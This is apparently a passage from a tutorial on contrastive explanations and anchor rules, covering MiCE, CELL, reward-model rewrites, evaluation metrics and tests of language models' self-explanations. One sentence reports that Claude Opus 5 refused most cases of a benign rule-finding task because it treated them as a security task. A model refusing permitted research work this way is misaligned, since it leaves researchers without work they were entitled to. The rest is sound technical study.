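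Ross and colleagues tested how much the gradients help by training another editor on randomly chosen gaps. The table gives the flip rate (the share of inputs that get the contrast label after editing) and the edit distance as a share of the original words.

| Task | Flip rate, gradients | Words changed | Flip rate, random gaps | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 100% | 17.3% | 100% | 25.7% |
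| Newsgroup topics | 99.2% | 26.1% | 96.8% | 37.8% |
| Multiple-choice questions (RACE) | 91.5% | 33.1% | 79.9% | 44.0% |

Masking words at random instead of by gradient still led to edits that changed the model's label for every film review, but the edits were about 50% larger. This is only a rough guide for an investigator with black-box access, because Ross and colleagues describe random masking as a change to the first stage, and their second stage normally uses gradients too. Without gradients, the investigator would have to estimate each word's influence by querying the model, as in input reduction.

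Training the editor with labels mattered even more. Without labels in either stage, MiCE still flipped the prediction for 99.4% of the film reviews but changed 36.9% of the words.

MiCE's edits were nearly as small as human ones. On 76 reviews where a person's edit had also flipped the classifier's prediction, people changed 14.9% of the words and MiCE 17.9%. However, MiCE edited only about 30% of the words that people had edited. It is designed to change the classifier's prediction, whereas people were trying to change what the review said.

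Changing the rating at the end of an enthusiastic review from "7/10" to "4/10" was enough to make the classifier label it negative, although the text was still full of praise. Ross and colleagues then looked at 902 reviews whose labels MiCE had flipped by changing at most 5% of the words. Edits that changed the label to negative disproportionately removed "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10", and those that changed it to positive disproportionately removed "4/10". They conclude that when a review contains a rating, the classifier may ignore the rest of the text.

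MiCE may change more than necessary, because it accepts the first version that works and doesn't test whether part of the edit would be enough. An investigator can trim the edit afterwards by undoing one change at a time, much as the searches for sufficient inputs remove one word at a time.

### Explaining a chatbot's answer

A chatbot's answer has no label to flip. CELL, a method by Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, replaces the label with a score that compares two answers:

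$$\min_{x} \; d(x_0, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g\bigl(x_0, \text{LLM}(x_0), \text{LLM}(x)\bigr) \ge \delta.$$

Here $x_0$ is the original prompt, $\text{LLM}(x)$ is the model's answer to $x$, $d$ is the number of pieces of the prompt the program has masked and refilled, and $\delta$ is the required score. The investigator chooses the scoring function $g$ to suit the question. One version uses another model to estimate how likely the new answer is to contradict the old one, then subtracts the same estimate for the old answer compared with itself. Another uses a separate model to measure how much less helpful the new answer is than the old one.

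In one of the paper's examples, Llama 3.1 8B answers a question about right-wing conservatism by calling political trends complex. When the question mentions only conservatism, the model gives the opposite answer. This suggests that the word "right-wing" changed the answer.

Luss and colleagues describe two searches that only need to query the model. The simpler one, m-CELL, masks and refills each piece of the prompt in turn, keeps the version with the highest score, and repeats this on the remaining pieces. Like a pass of backward selection, it needs up to $n(n+1)/2$ queries for $n$ pieces. If each word is a piece, that is up to 210 queries for a 20-word prompt and 45,150 for a 300-word document.

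The other search, CELL itself, works within a fixed number of queries. It starts from several altered prompts, some made from the original and some from earlier attempts, and tries a few further changes to each. It then keeps roughly the best half, tries more changes to each, and repeats this until a score reaches $\delta$ or the queries run out, so most of the queries go to the promising prompts. When Luss and colleagues used it to explain summaries of news articles, the number of queries levelled off as the documents got longer.

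They also tested both searches on 500 short prompts about moral questions. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B when the new answer had to contradict the old one.

| Size of each piece | Flip rate, m-CELL | Flip rate, CELL | Words changed, m-CELL | Words changed, CELL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 56% | 58% | 17% | 19% |
| 2 words | 59% | 71% | 25% | 26% |
| 3 words | 54% | 68% | 34% | 32% |

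Splitting the input into larger pieces leaves fewer combinations to search but requires larger edits. A less helpful answer was easier to get than a contradictory one, with flip rates of 85% to 95% for the same model.

As a baseline, Luss and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to edit each prompt, with as few changes as possible, so that the new answer would contradict the original answer. The edited prompts produced a contradiction in 12% to 15% of cases, compared with 75% to 85% for CELL. CELL had an advantage in this comparison because it tries many prompts and gets a score for each, while the baseline gets one attempt and no feedback.

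Chance may also have helped CELL. These tests used temperatures from 0.25 to 1.75, and a search that keeps the most contradictory of many answers will tend to select answers that differ by chance. Comparing repeated answers to the original and edited prompts would show whether the edit caused the contradiction.

### Explaining a preference between two answers

Language models learn partly from *reward models*, which score answers to a prompt and are meant to predict which ones people would prefer. A single score means little, but which of two answers scores higher can be treated as a label. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, use this label to explain why a reward model scores one answer higher than another.

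For each pair of answers the reward model has compared, GPT-4o makes the preferred answer worse and the rejected answer better in 15 respects, such as harmlessness, clarity and relevance. Each rewrite targets one attribute. GPT-4o first picks out the words related to it, then rewrites the answer around them. If the reward model scores a worsened answer below the one it originally rejected, its preference has flipped and the rewrite is a contrastive example. Otherwise the rewrite is a *semifactual*, a change that leaves the preference the same. The method produces 30 rewrites per pair, each with a new score, and requires no access to the reward model's internals.

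Jiang and colleagues tested the method on three datasets and three reward models with 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters. They measured how often at least one rewrite of each answer flipped the preference. On questions where harmlessness was at stake, this happened in 69% of comparisons, compared with 22% when GPT-4o made 15 random changes to each answer and 26% with Polyjuice, an older editing program based on GPT-2. For longer answers, of about 800 words, the rate was 33%, compared with 4% for random changes. Most of the advantage came from telling GPT-4o in which direction to change each answer, because random changes rarely make a rejected answer better.

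GPT-4o made large changes to the text. On the helpfulness dataset, the edit distance of its rewrites averaged 0.61 of the original's length, compared with 0.48 for Polyjuice. But its rewrites preserved more of the meaning, with an average embedding distance of 0.28 compared with 0.40. Which method stayed closer to the original therefore depends on the measure.

Counting flips by attribute over many comparisons gives a profile of each reward model. One of the three was trained on the harmlessness dataset, and its preferences flipped most often when GPT-4o made the chosen answer more harmful, more forthcoming, less sensitive or less neutral. The other two had different profiles for these rewrites. The first model's profile fits its training data, which is some evidence that the profiles reflect real differences.

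In one comparison, the same reward model correctly gave the higher score to a refusal to advise on betting on dog fights. But the refusal's score rose when GPT-4o made it disrespectful or added false information to it. Jiang and colleagues found that two reward models with 8 billion parameters also tended to score disrespectful answers higher.

The cause of a flip is harder to identify than the flip itself, because when GPT-4o makes an answer less helpful, it may also make the answer shorter or vaguer, and the reward model may respond to those changes. An investigator could have another model rate each rewrite on all 15 attributes to see which ones changed.

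### Flip rate, closeness and fluency

Researchers judge contrastive examples mainly by how often a method changes the label (flip rate), how close its examples are to the original inputs (edit or embedding distance), and whether they read like ordinary text (fluency). A common measure of fluency is *perplexity*, which is low when a language model predicts each word well from the others. MiCE uses a related measure, dividing a language model's prediction error on the edited text by its error on the original, so a value of 1 means the edit did not change the error.

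No single measure is enough, because a useless method can score well on closeness, fluency or flip rate. A method that returns every text unchanged has perfect closeness and fluency but a flip rate of zero. One that replaces every positive review with "This film is terrible" produces fluent text and will flip nearly all the labels, but we learn nothing about the original reviews. Real methods lie between these extremes and have to balance the measures. Larger edits make a flip more likely but reduce closeness, and the single word that moves a classifier most may not fit the sentence.

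In their 2024 comparison, McAleese and Keane measured these trade-offs on 1,000 film-review sentences (SST-2) and 1,000 question-sentence pairs (QNLI), where a BERT classifier decides whether the sentence answers the question. HotFlip uses gradients to choose replacement words. CLOSS also uses gradients but chooses among words that a language model rates as plausible. FIZLE prompts GPT-4-Turbo to rewrite the text, either directly or, in the guided version, after identifying the important words.

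| Method | SST-2 flip rate | SST-2 similarity | SST-2 perplexity | QNLI flip rate | QNLI similarity | QNLI perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 0.86 | 653 | 88% | 0.92 | 132 |
| CLOSS | 96% | 0.75 | 489 | 99% | 0.95 | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 0.53 | 139 | 39% | 0.69 | 80 |
| FIZLE, direct | 88% | 0.70 | 277 | 42% | 0.77 | 69 |
| FIZLE, guided | 85% | 0.72 | 312 | 26% | 0.85 | 80 |

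Similarity is 1 minus the normalised edit distance. HotFlip's outputs were the closest to the film reviews but the least natural, and it failed on more than a third of the reviews. On QNLI, the guided version of FIZLE made smaller edits and flipped fewer labels than the direct version.

GPT-4-Turbo did well on sentiment, where the necessary edit is often obvious, such as changing "loved" to "hated". It did much worse on QNLI, and McAleese and Keane suggest that finding the important words there may require gradients. Their experiment can't establish this, because the methods also differ in how much feedback they get from the classifier. CLOSS tests many substitutions, whereas FIZLE writes its edit before the classifier is run on it. If each attempt had an independent 42% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed 93% of the time. Attempts on the same text aren't independent,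 so the real gain would be smaller, but an investigator who can query the classifier has no reason to stop at one. The results date from 2024, and newer language models may make better edits.

The average edit distance can mislead if researchers compute it only for edits that flipped the label, because a method that fails on every difficult text will seem to make smaller edits than one that succeeds on them. Researchers can compare methods fairly by averaging over the texts that every method flipped and reporting the flip rate separately.

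### Is a contrastive example just an adversarial example?

An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. In images, people often can't see the alteration. Finding an adversarial example, like finding a counterfactual, means minimising the distance to the original while changing the label, and Wachter and colleagues concede that it is "a counterfactual by a different name". This seems a serious problem for using counterfactuals as explanations, since researchers treat adversarial examples as evidence that a model behaves inexplicably.

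Wachter and colleagues distinguish adversarial examples from good explanations in two ways. The usual adversarial methods make tiny changes to many features, while a good explanation changes a few. The images these methods produce also lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they don't describe anything that could have happened.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both replies. Other researchers had shown that changing a single pixel is usually enough to make an image classifier return a wrong class. No change could involve fewer features, yet it explains nothing to a person looking at the image. Altered images can also occur in the real world, since they have fooled classifiers even after being printed and photographed with a cheap camera.

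Browne and Swift argue that the difference lies in what the changed features mean to people. An applicant knows what an income is and can judge whether a bank should consider it, but a pixel's brightness has no such meaning on its own. They conclude that explaining networks that work on raw data will require finding meaningful features inside them, which black-box access doesn't allow.

This argument is weaker for text, because words already have meaning. Ross and colleagues instead distinguish adversarial from contrastive examples by whether the correct label can change. An adversarial example leaves the correct label unchanged, so the model's new output is an error, while a contrastive example may change the correct label too. If "I loved the film" becomes "I hated the film", the classifier's output should change too.

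However, the two categories overlap, because an adversarial example can also be a good explanation of a model's mistake. The review whose predicted label turned negative when its rating dropped from 7/10 to 4/10 still praised the film, so a reader could reasonably call the edit adversarial. Yet it was one of the most informative edits in the study, because it pointed to a pattern in the classifier's behavior that showed up in many other reviews.

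The one-pixel change is useful only for its own image. An investigator can test whether an edit applies more widely by trying it on other inputs. If changing the rating flips the label of 80 out of 100 other enthusiastic reviews, the edit revealed a pattern. If it flips only two or three, the first review was probably close to the decision boundary.

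## Whether language models can supply these explanations themselves

When the model under study is a language model, an investigator can skip the search and ask it for either a contrastive example, which is then *self-generated*, or a minimal sufficient input. This takes one extra query instead of dozens or hundreds, but the answer is only a claim about the model's behaviour and may be false. Luss and colleagues used a version of this shortcut as their baseline for CELL, and it usually failed.

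### Testing the answer in a new conversation

An investigator can test a self-generated contrastive example in four steps:

1. Send the input in a new conversation and record the label. The explanation then concerns the label that the model actually returned, which may not be the correct one.
2. Ask for an edited input that would get the contrast label, listing the values that each feature can take and defining distance. This discourages impossible edits, such as a house with 3.7 floors, and removes any doubt about what counts as a small change.
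3. Send the edited input in another new conversation, with the same question as in step 1 and nothing else. The model then can't copy the contrast label from the earlier request.
4. Compare the edit with the nearest contrastive example, if an external search can find it. Without this step, a model could pass by rewriting the whole input.

If the model's outputs vary, repeating steps 1 and 3 shows whether the label changed by chance.

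Suppose a language model followed the same rule as the toy classifier and proposed "awful cast, not bad" as a negative version of "great cast, not bad". Step 3 would return "positive" because "not bad" is still there. "Awful plot, not good" would pass step 3, but step 4 would show that it changes three words when two are enough. The earlier tests of a minimal sufficient input also work here, with each query in a new conversation.

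Step 3 matters in practice because the earlier conversation can change how a model answers its edited input. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets. They ran each edited input once alone and once with the earlier conversation included. One task was to revise a school maths problem so that its answer became a given number. Mistral Small (24 billion parameters) gave that number for none of its revised problems when given them alone, but for 86% when the conversation was included. The problems were the same, so the apparent success came from the conversation. Including the conversation can also lower the success rate, which fell from 65% to 35% for Llama 3.1 8B on financial tweets.

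In one of the maths problems, a box holds 2 pounds of jelly beans, brownies triple the weight, someone adds 2 more pounds of jelly beans, and gummy worms double the total to 16 pounds. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to change the problem so that the answer would be 25. It changed the first 2 pounds to 3, which gives 22 (3.5 would have worked). It then got the edited problem wrong too, answering 26 in a new conversation. The success rates of 0% to 13% on these problems therefore partly reflect mistakes in arithmetic. Reaching a specific number is also harder than moving an input to the other side of a yes-or-no decision.

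The models did much better on sentences from film reviews, where six of the seven got the intended label for 84% to 99% of their edited sentences. But the average normalised edit distance for these six was between 42% and 76%. These edits look larger than necessary, but that is hard to prove without knowing the smallest edit that would have worked.

### Edits that go too far or not far enough

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, solved this problem by using tables small enough to query in full. The models had to predict:

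- whether a person earns more than $50,000, from age and education (1,920 possible rows);
- whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, from its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors (1,600 rows);
- whether a patient has heart disease, from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol (1,936 rows).

The researchers collected each model's label for every row. They could then look up whether an edit flipped the label and which row with the other label was nearest.

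They measured distance with a formula known as Gower's distance, which averages the change in each column as a share of that column's range:

$$d(z, z') = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p} \frac{|z_k - z'_k|}{\max(z_k) - \min(z_k)}.$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are two rows and $p$ is the number of columns. House areas run from 500 to 10,000 square feet, so a change of 500 square feet gives $500/9{,}500 \approx 0.053$ for that column and 0.013 after averaging over four columns. Turning a house of 2,000 square feet with two bedrooms, one bathroom and one floor into the largest house in the table gives a distance of 0.90. The *excess distance* is the distance of an edit minus the distance to the nearest contrastive example. If the nearest house with the other label is at distance 0.40, the change to the largest house has an excess distance of 0.50.

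Mayne and colleagues made two separate requests for each row. In one, they asked only for a revised row that would get the other label. In the other, they asked for the smallest such revision, one that falls "just the other side of your internal decision boundary", and explained the distance formula. The table averages their results over seven models: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two DeepSeek-R1 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. The excess distances cover only edits that flipped the label.

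| Task | Flip rate, any edit | Excess distance, any edit | Flip rate, smallest edit | Excess distance, smallest edit | Nearest example found, smallest edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 | 18% |
| House price | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 | 12% |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 | 14% |

With the first request, the models usually flipped the label by changing the input far more than necessary. When o3 had to raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, it returned the largest house in the table in 46% of cases. That answer is correct but doesn't show where the model's prediction changes. With the second request, most edits were too small to change the label.

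The small excess distances for the second request look better than they are, because a tiny edit works only on a row that was already close to the decision boundary. About 54% of the small edits that worked were the nearest possible, but that may reflect the starting rows more than the models' precision, because the smallest possible step can't overshoot.

The trade-off persisted when Mayne and colleagues tried three other distance measures and 20 rewordings of each request on Llama 3.3 70B, and when they sampled answers at a temperature of 1.

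### Larger models and evidence that people marked

How often a model's edits flip its own label depends strongly on the model's size. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on film reviews and on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people marked the words that justify each label. It asked each model to make minimal edits that would change its own label, then classify the edited text.

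They also measured the share of changed words that people had marked as evidence. If a reader marks "great" and "not bad" in the running example, "awful cast, not good" scores 100%, since both changed words are marked. "Awful plot, not good" scores 67%, because nobody marked "cast". The table gives the smallest and largest model of each family.

| Task | Model | Flip rate | Edits on marked evidence |
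|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Llama 1B | 3% | 33% |
| Film reviews | Llama 70B | 82% | 44% |
| Film reviews | Qwen 1.5B | 17% | 29% |
| Film reviews | Qwen 72B | 94% | 54% |
| e-SNLI | Llama 1B | 22% | 24% |
| e-SNLI | Llama 70B | 87% | 49% |
| e-SNLI | Qwen 1.5B | 53% | 32% |
| e-SNLI | Qwen 72B | 94% | 49% |

In a regression over all the settings, each doubling of model size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the flip rate and 3 points in the share of edits on marked evidence. Part of the rise in flip rates may come from better classification. A model that labels nearly every review "positive" will have a low flip rate however well it edits, because its label will rarely change when the text does.

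Dehghanighobadi and colleagues got results that mostly agree with those of Kalyvas and colleagues, even though they wrote that smaller models tend to succeed more often. When the models saw only the edited text, the larger model in a family did better in 12 of 18 comparisons, worse in five and equally well in one.

Kalyvas and colleagues interpret edits to words that annotators marked as a sign that larger models find the evidence behind their own decisions. The measure supports a narrower conclusion, because it compares the edits with human judgement, not with what the model uses. If a classifier relies on "7/10" and annotators marked only the praise, an edit to the rating would count as a miss even though it identifies the classifier's evidence. Random edits would also hit marked words roughly in proportion to how much of the text annotators marked, so 49% means more if they marked a tenth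 of the words than if they marked half.

A different prompt can raise this score without making the explanation more accurate. One prompt had the model list the words that had caused its label and then change only words from that list. This gave the highest share of edits on marked evidence in 15 of 20 settings. Kalyvas and colleagues say that it also lowered the flip rate, but compared with the plain request, it raised the rate in 11 settings and lowered it in nine. Those nine include all six settings with Qwen models of 14 billion parameters or more, where the edits looked more sensible to people but were less likely to change the label.

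### Searching with an exact checker

A model that can't predict its own labels might still find a good explanation if it can run tests. In *Procedure without Judgment*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) let language models run tests on the decisions of a separate program, GlassGate, rather than on their own. GlassGate blocks or allows requests from AI agents according to nine rules that the models never see. Each request has ten features, such as the tool, the target domain and whether the data include passwords or other credentials. There are 124,416 possible requests, few enough for the researchers to work out every correct explanation.

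The task was to find a minimal sufficient set of features, meaning that fixing their values guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take. This is a stricter test than masking the other features once. In one example, GlassGate blocks an email to a public website. The tool, the target domain and the presence of credentials are together enough to guarantee the block. The request also contains personal data and comes from a user with two earlier violations, but neither fact is needed.

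A model had 30 turns and could do three things:

- query GlassGate on an altered request;
- ask a checker whether a set of features is sufficient;
- submit a final set.

A submission scored as exact only if it was sufficient and removing any feature would make it insufficient. A simple algorithm, the single pass described earlier for monotone searches, always finds such a set with ten checks. This search is monotone because fixing more features never makes a sufficient set insufficient.

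Arunkumar and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 was exact in 58% of 120 cases, Claude Sonnet 5 in 50% and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in 16%. Claude Opus 5 was exact in all 21 cases it answered, but these were easier than average, and it refused the rest because it treated them as a security task. Flash-Lite's sets were sufficient in 94% of cases, so its main fault was including unnecessary features, about two per answer.

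The researchers then added an instruction to remove features one at a time and check again. The exact rate rose to 75% for Haiku and 43% for Flash-Lite. On three published access policies, Haiku's rate rose from about 60% to 100%. Sonnet hardly improved on GlassGate, because in 55 of the 120 cases it replied in ordinary prose instead of the required format and scored zero. When it did submit a set, the set was exact more than 90% of the time, with or without the instruction.

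Arunkumar and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, on worked solutions, some from the algorithm and others from Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The table gives each model's share of exact answers. Every model received the extra instruction.

| Model | GlassGate | Three published policies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 0% | 8% |
| Trained on 148 solutions by Opus and Sonnet | 53% | 50% |
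| The same, then rewarded for exact answers | 56% | 54% |
| Trained on 148 solutions by the algorithm | 69% | 40% |
| Trained on 2,000 solutions by the algorithm | 92% | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no extra training | 81% | 100% |

The best trained model matched Haiku on GlassGate but not elsewhere. Its answers on the new policies were still sufficient in 94% of cases, but they often included unnecessary features. It had apparently learned a sequence of checks suited to GlassGate rather than a general way to shorten a set of features.

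Rewarding the model for exact answers did little to improve its accuracy. With the first reward formula, the model learned to add features, since a larger set is more likely to be sufficient. A corrected formula penalised extra features, but accuracy rose only from 53% to 56%, which could easily be due to chance. A second run with the same formula ended at 6%.

### Training a model to predict the effect of a removed hint

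Training can also target a model's predictions about itself. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) added a line such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions. They recorded how Qwen3-8B answered with and without the hint, then trained a copy of the model to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. The original model stayed fixed, so strictly speaking the copy learned to explain the original model rather than itself.

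The trained copy got both parts of the prediction right for 83.4% of new questions, compared with 8.9% for untrained Qwen3-8B. The untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half the answers would change. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data about Qwen, got both parts right for 58.1%.

Li and colleagues attribute Qwen's lead over Llama partly to "privileged access", meaning that a model can draw on its own internals in a way that another model can't. At least some of the lead has a simpler explanation. Predicting the new answer requires knowing what Qwen would answer without the hint, and a copy of Qwen could find this by answering the question itself, since it is likely to favour the same answer. It wouldn't need any insight into how the hint had influenced the original. The experiment also involves only one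 kind of edit at a fixed place in the prompt, so success doesn't establish that the copy could find the nearest contrastive example among thousands of rows.

Language models' explanations of their own behaviour may be more useful for some tasks than for others. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that these explanations help predict a model's behaviour, based on tests with nearby rows from real tables. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, using Qwen3-8B and the far larger Qwen3.5-397B. Other language models tried to predict what each Qwen model would do on altered prompts. Before the Qwen models were trained to explain themselves, their explanations gave the predictors no advantage. After training, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific and confident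 but often wrong.

### Missing knowledge or a misread instruction

The small edits in Mayne and colleagues' experiment may have failed because the models lack access to their own decision boundaries, or because they misinterpret the instruction to make a minimal change. The oversized edits need neither explanation, since the first request did not specify a small change.

Misreading "minimal" does not seem to explain all of the models' failures. The prompt defined distance, and Mayne and colleagues tested whether the models could use the definition by asking which of four houses was closest to a given one. The two DeepSeek-R1 models and o3 chose correctly in 98% to 100% of trials, and the other four models in 58% to 72%. Confusion about distance might explain some of the weaker models' failures, but o3 made no mistakes on this test, and on every task at least half of its small edits still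 failed to flip the label.

The models may have misread a different part of the instruction, which referred to their *own* decision. In 30 reasoning transcripts from the larger DeepSeek-R1 model, Mayne and colleagues found general remarks about what makes houses expensive, but no explicit attempt by the model to predict its own label. They then gave the model a six-step plan that included making such predictions. It followed the plan, but the flip rate rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the predictions were often wrong. In one transcript, the model reasoned that cutting a house from 10,000 to 9,500 square feet would probably bring the price below $1.5 million.

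The large gain from the extra instruction in Arunkumar and colleagues' study does not clearly favour the second explanation, because their models could use the checker to test whether each smaller set still worked. The models in the house-price task had to guess, and an instruction to keep shrinking an edit is of little use without a way to tell when to stop.

The decision boundary was stable enough to learn. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of the edits that failed with the original wording also failed with every rewording. The higher flip rates on film reviews are also consistent with models being unable to locate the boundary precisely. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" moves a review well across the boundary, so the edit can work without the model locating it exactly. A small edit to a house's size works only if the model can locate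 the boundary to within a few hundred square feet.

The stronger models, at least, therefore seem to fail because they lack the necessary knowledge rather than because they misread the instruction. This limit may not be permanent. Mayne and colleagues point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting its own answers in another conversation, and Li and colleagues got much better predictions after rewarding something close to that.

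Most of the tested models are old as of October 2026. The newest in Mayne and colleagues' study, o3 and GPT-4.1, date from April 2025. Kalyvas and colleagues published in 2026 but used Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models from 2024. Arunkumar and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5, but only on the decisions of a separate program. Newer models may well flip labels more reliably, since size helped so much. It is less certain that they will find nearer examples, because Mayne and colleagues saw no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its results.

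An experiment on current models could separate the two explanations more directly. Investigators would repeat the house-price task, but give the model a tool that returns the label it assigns to any row in a new conversation. If the model then found the nearest example, its earlier errors would have come only from lacking the labels. If its edits were still too large or too small, the cause would be how it interpreted the instruction or carried out the search.

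## How anchor rules are built

An anchor rule is a claim about how often the model repeats its prediction when the rule holds. A program that builds one therefore has to estimate this rate for many candidate rules without sending the model an impractical number of queries.

### Precision and coverage

Ribeiro and colleagues treat a rule $A$ as a set of conditions that the original input $x$ meets. For text, each condition requires a particular word to be present. The *precision* of the rule is the share of perturbed inputs satisfying it that get the original label, and its *coverage* is the share of all perturbed inputs that satisfy it:

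$$\text{prec}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(z \mid A)}\bigl[\mathbf{1}_{f(z) = f(x)}\bigr], \qquad \text{cov}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\bigl[A(z)\bigr].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over perturbed inputs $z$, the symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the two labels match and 0 otherwise, and $A(z)$ equals 1 when $z$ satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise. An anchor rule has to be precise enough, and among the rules that are, Ribeiro and colleagues prefer the one with the greatest coverage:

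$$\max_{A} \; \text{cov}(A) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P\bigl(\text{prec}(A) \ge \tau\bigr) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

A rule must have a precision of at least $\tau$, usually 0.95. The program can only estimate a rule's true precision from a random sample, so a rule below $\tau$ may appear to meet the threshold by chance. The accepted probability of this mistake is $\delta$, usually 0.05.

For the running example, "great cast, not bad", suppose $D$ keeps each word with probability one half and masks it otherwise. When we measure a rule's precision, we always keep the words in the rule.

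| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| no conditions | 0.625 | 1 |
| {cast} | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| {not} | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| {bad} | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| {great} | 1 | 0.5 |
| {not, bad} | 1 | 0.25 |
| all four words | 1 | 0.0625 |

As before, the toy classifier returns "positive" for 62.5% of the copies when any word can be masked, and for 75% when "not" is never masked. The rules {great} and {not, bad} both have perfect precision, but {great} covers twice as many copies, so it is the anchor rule.

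The rule's coverage of 0.5 comes entirely from the coin flips in $D$ and doesn't measure how common "great" is in real reviews. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023), a mathematical study of anchor rules for text, instead defines coverage as the share of documents in a collection that contain the rule's words. A reader who wants to know how often a rule will be useful needs this second figure.

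A precision of 0.95 also allows exceptions, and the rule doesn't show where they are. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that if the model could be an arbitrarily complex decision tree, a rule with precision below 1 is not informative. The exceptions could include the inputs a reader asks about. A rule with precision 1 and some coverage is informative even then, because it fixes the label across a whole region. Limiting the tree's complexity makes imperfect rules informative too. The result concerns what a reader can deduce with certainty. An input drawn at random from $D(z \mid A)$ still has a 95% chance of receiving the original label when the rule's precision is 0.95.

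### Adding one condition at a time

A text of 20 words has more than a million possible rules, so the program can't test them all. The simplest search that Ribeiro and colleagues describe starts with the empty rule, which every input satisfies, and repeats three steps:

1. Add each unused condition to the current rule, which gives one candidate per condition.
2. Estimate the precision of each candidate and keep the highest.
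3. Stop if the estimate is high and certain enough to meet the definition.

On the running example, the empty rule fails. The program then compares the four one-word rules, chooses {great} and stops.

Starting with no words is less of a problem here than in a search for a minimal sufficient input, where no single word of "not really all that bad" stood out. Random copies give the words different precisions. When every copy keeps "not", half also keep "bad", so {not} has a precision of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for {really}.

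A search that keeps only one rule can still miss a better one. Suppose another classifier returns "positive" if a text contains both "not" and "bad", or "truly" and at least two of the words "warm", "funny", "sharp" and "sweet". The input contains all seven words. The best single word is "truly", with a precision of 0.77, while "not" and "bad" reach 0.67 each. The search therefore chooses "truly", has to add two more words, and returns, for instance, {truly, warm, funny}, with a coverage of 0.125. It never tests {not, bad}, which has the same precision and twice the coverage.

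Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use a beam search, which keeps the $B$ most precise rules in each round, with $B = 10$. In this example, it would keep all seven one-word rules and find {not, bad} in the next round. The program also stores the passing rule with the greatest coverage so far and discards any candidate that doesn't cover more, because adding conditions to a rule can't increase its coverage. In the running example, {great} passes with a coverage of 0.5 and every two-word rule covers only 0.25, so the search ends.

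When $D$ keeps each word with probability one half, a rule with $k$ words has coverage $2^{-k}$, so the shortest rule always has the greatest coverage. This does not hold for tabular data, where a rule with the two conditions "country = United States" and "race = white" may cover far more people than a rule with the single condition "occupation = farming".

### Deciding which rule to sample next

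Each round of the search has to find the most precise candidate rules with as few queries as possible. This is a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payout rates and tries to find the best one in a limited number of plays. Here, each candidate rule is a machine. To play it, the program draws a perturbed input that satisfies the rule and queries the model. The play scores 1 if the label matches the original and 0 if it doesn't, so the average score is the rule's precision.

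Sampling every candidate rule equally would waste queries on clearly bad ones, so Ribeiro and colleagues use the KL-LUCB algorithm from Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan (2013). That paper, *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection*, compares "racing" strategies, which sample all surviving options equally and drop the losers, with "smart sampling", which uses the results so far to decide what to sample next. It reports strong evidence in favour of smart sampling.

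KL-LUCB keeps a lower and an upper confidence bound on each rule's precision. At each step, it takes one sample for the rule with the highest estimate and one for whichever other rule has the highest upper bound. It stops when the second rule's upper bound is no more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$ above the first rule's lower bound. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the first rule's true precision is then within $\varepsilon$ of the best candidate's. Ribeiro and colleagues set $\varepsilon = 0.1$. A tolerance this large may produce a longer rule than necessary, but the final rule must still pass a separate test against $\tau$.

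The bounds use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly a true rate $q$ would account for an observed rate $p$:

$$\text{KL}(p, q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1 - p)\ln\frac{1 - p}{1 - q}.$$

If a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ samples agree with the original label, the lower bound is the smallest $q$ for which $n \cdot \text{KL}(\hat{p}, q) \le \beta$, and the upper bound is the largest such $q$. The *exploration term* $\beta$ controls how far apart the bounds are. We use $\beta = \ln(1/\delta) = \ln 20 \approx 3.0$ to keep the arithmetic simple. The real algorithm uses a larger value that grows with the number of candidates and steps, because checking many rules repeatedly creates more chances for a lucky result.

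Suppose the program has taken ten samples for each one-word rule in the running example.

| Rule | Agreements in 10 samples | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| {great} | 10 | 0.74 | 1 |
| {not} | 8 | – | 0.98 |
| {bad} | 7 | – | 0.95 |
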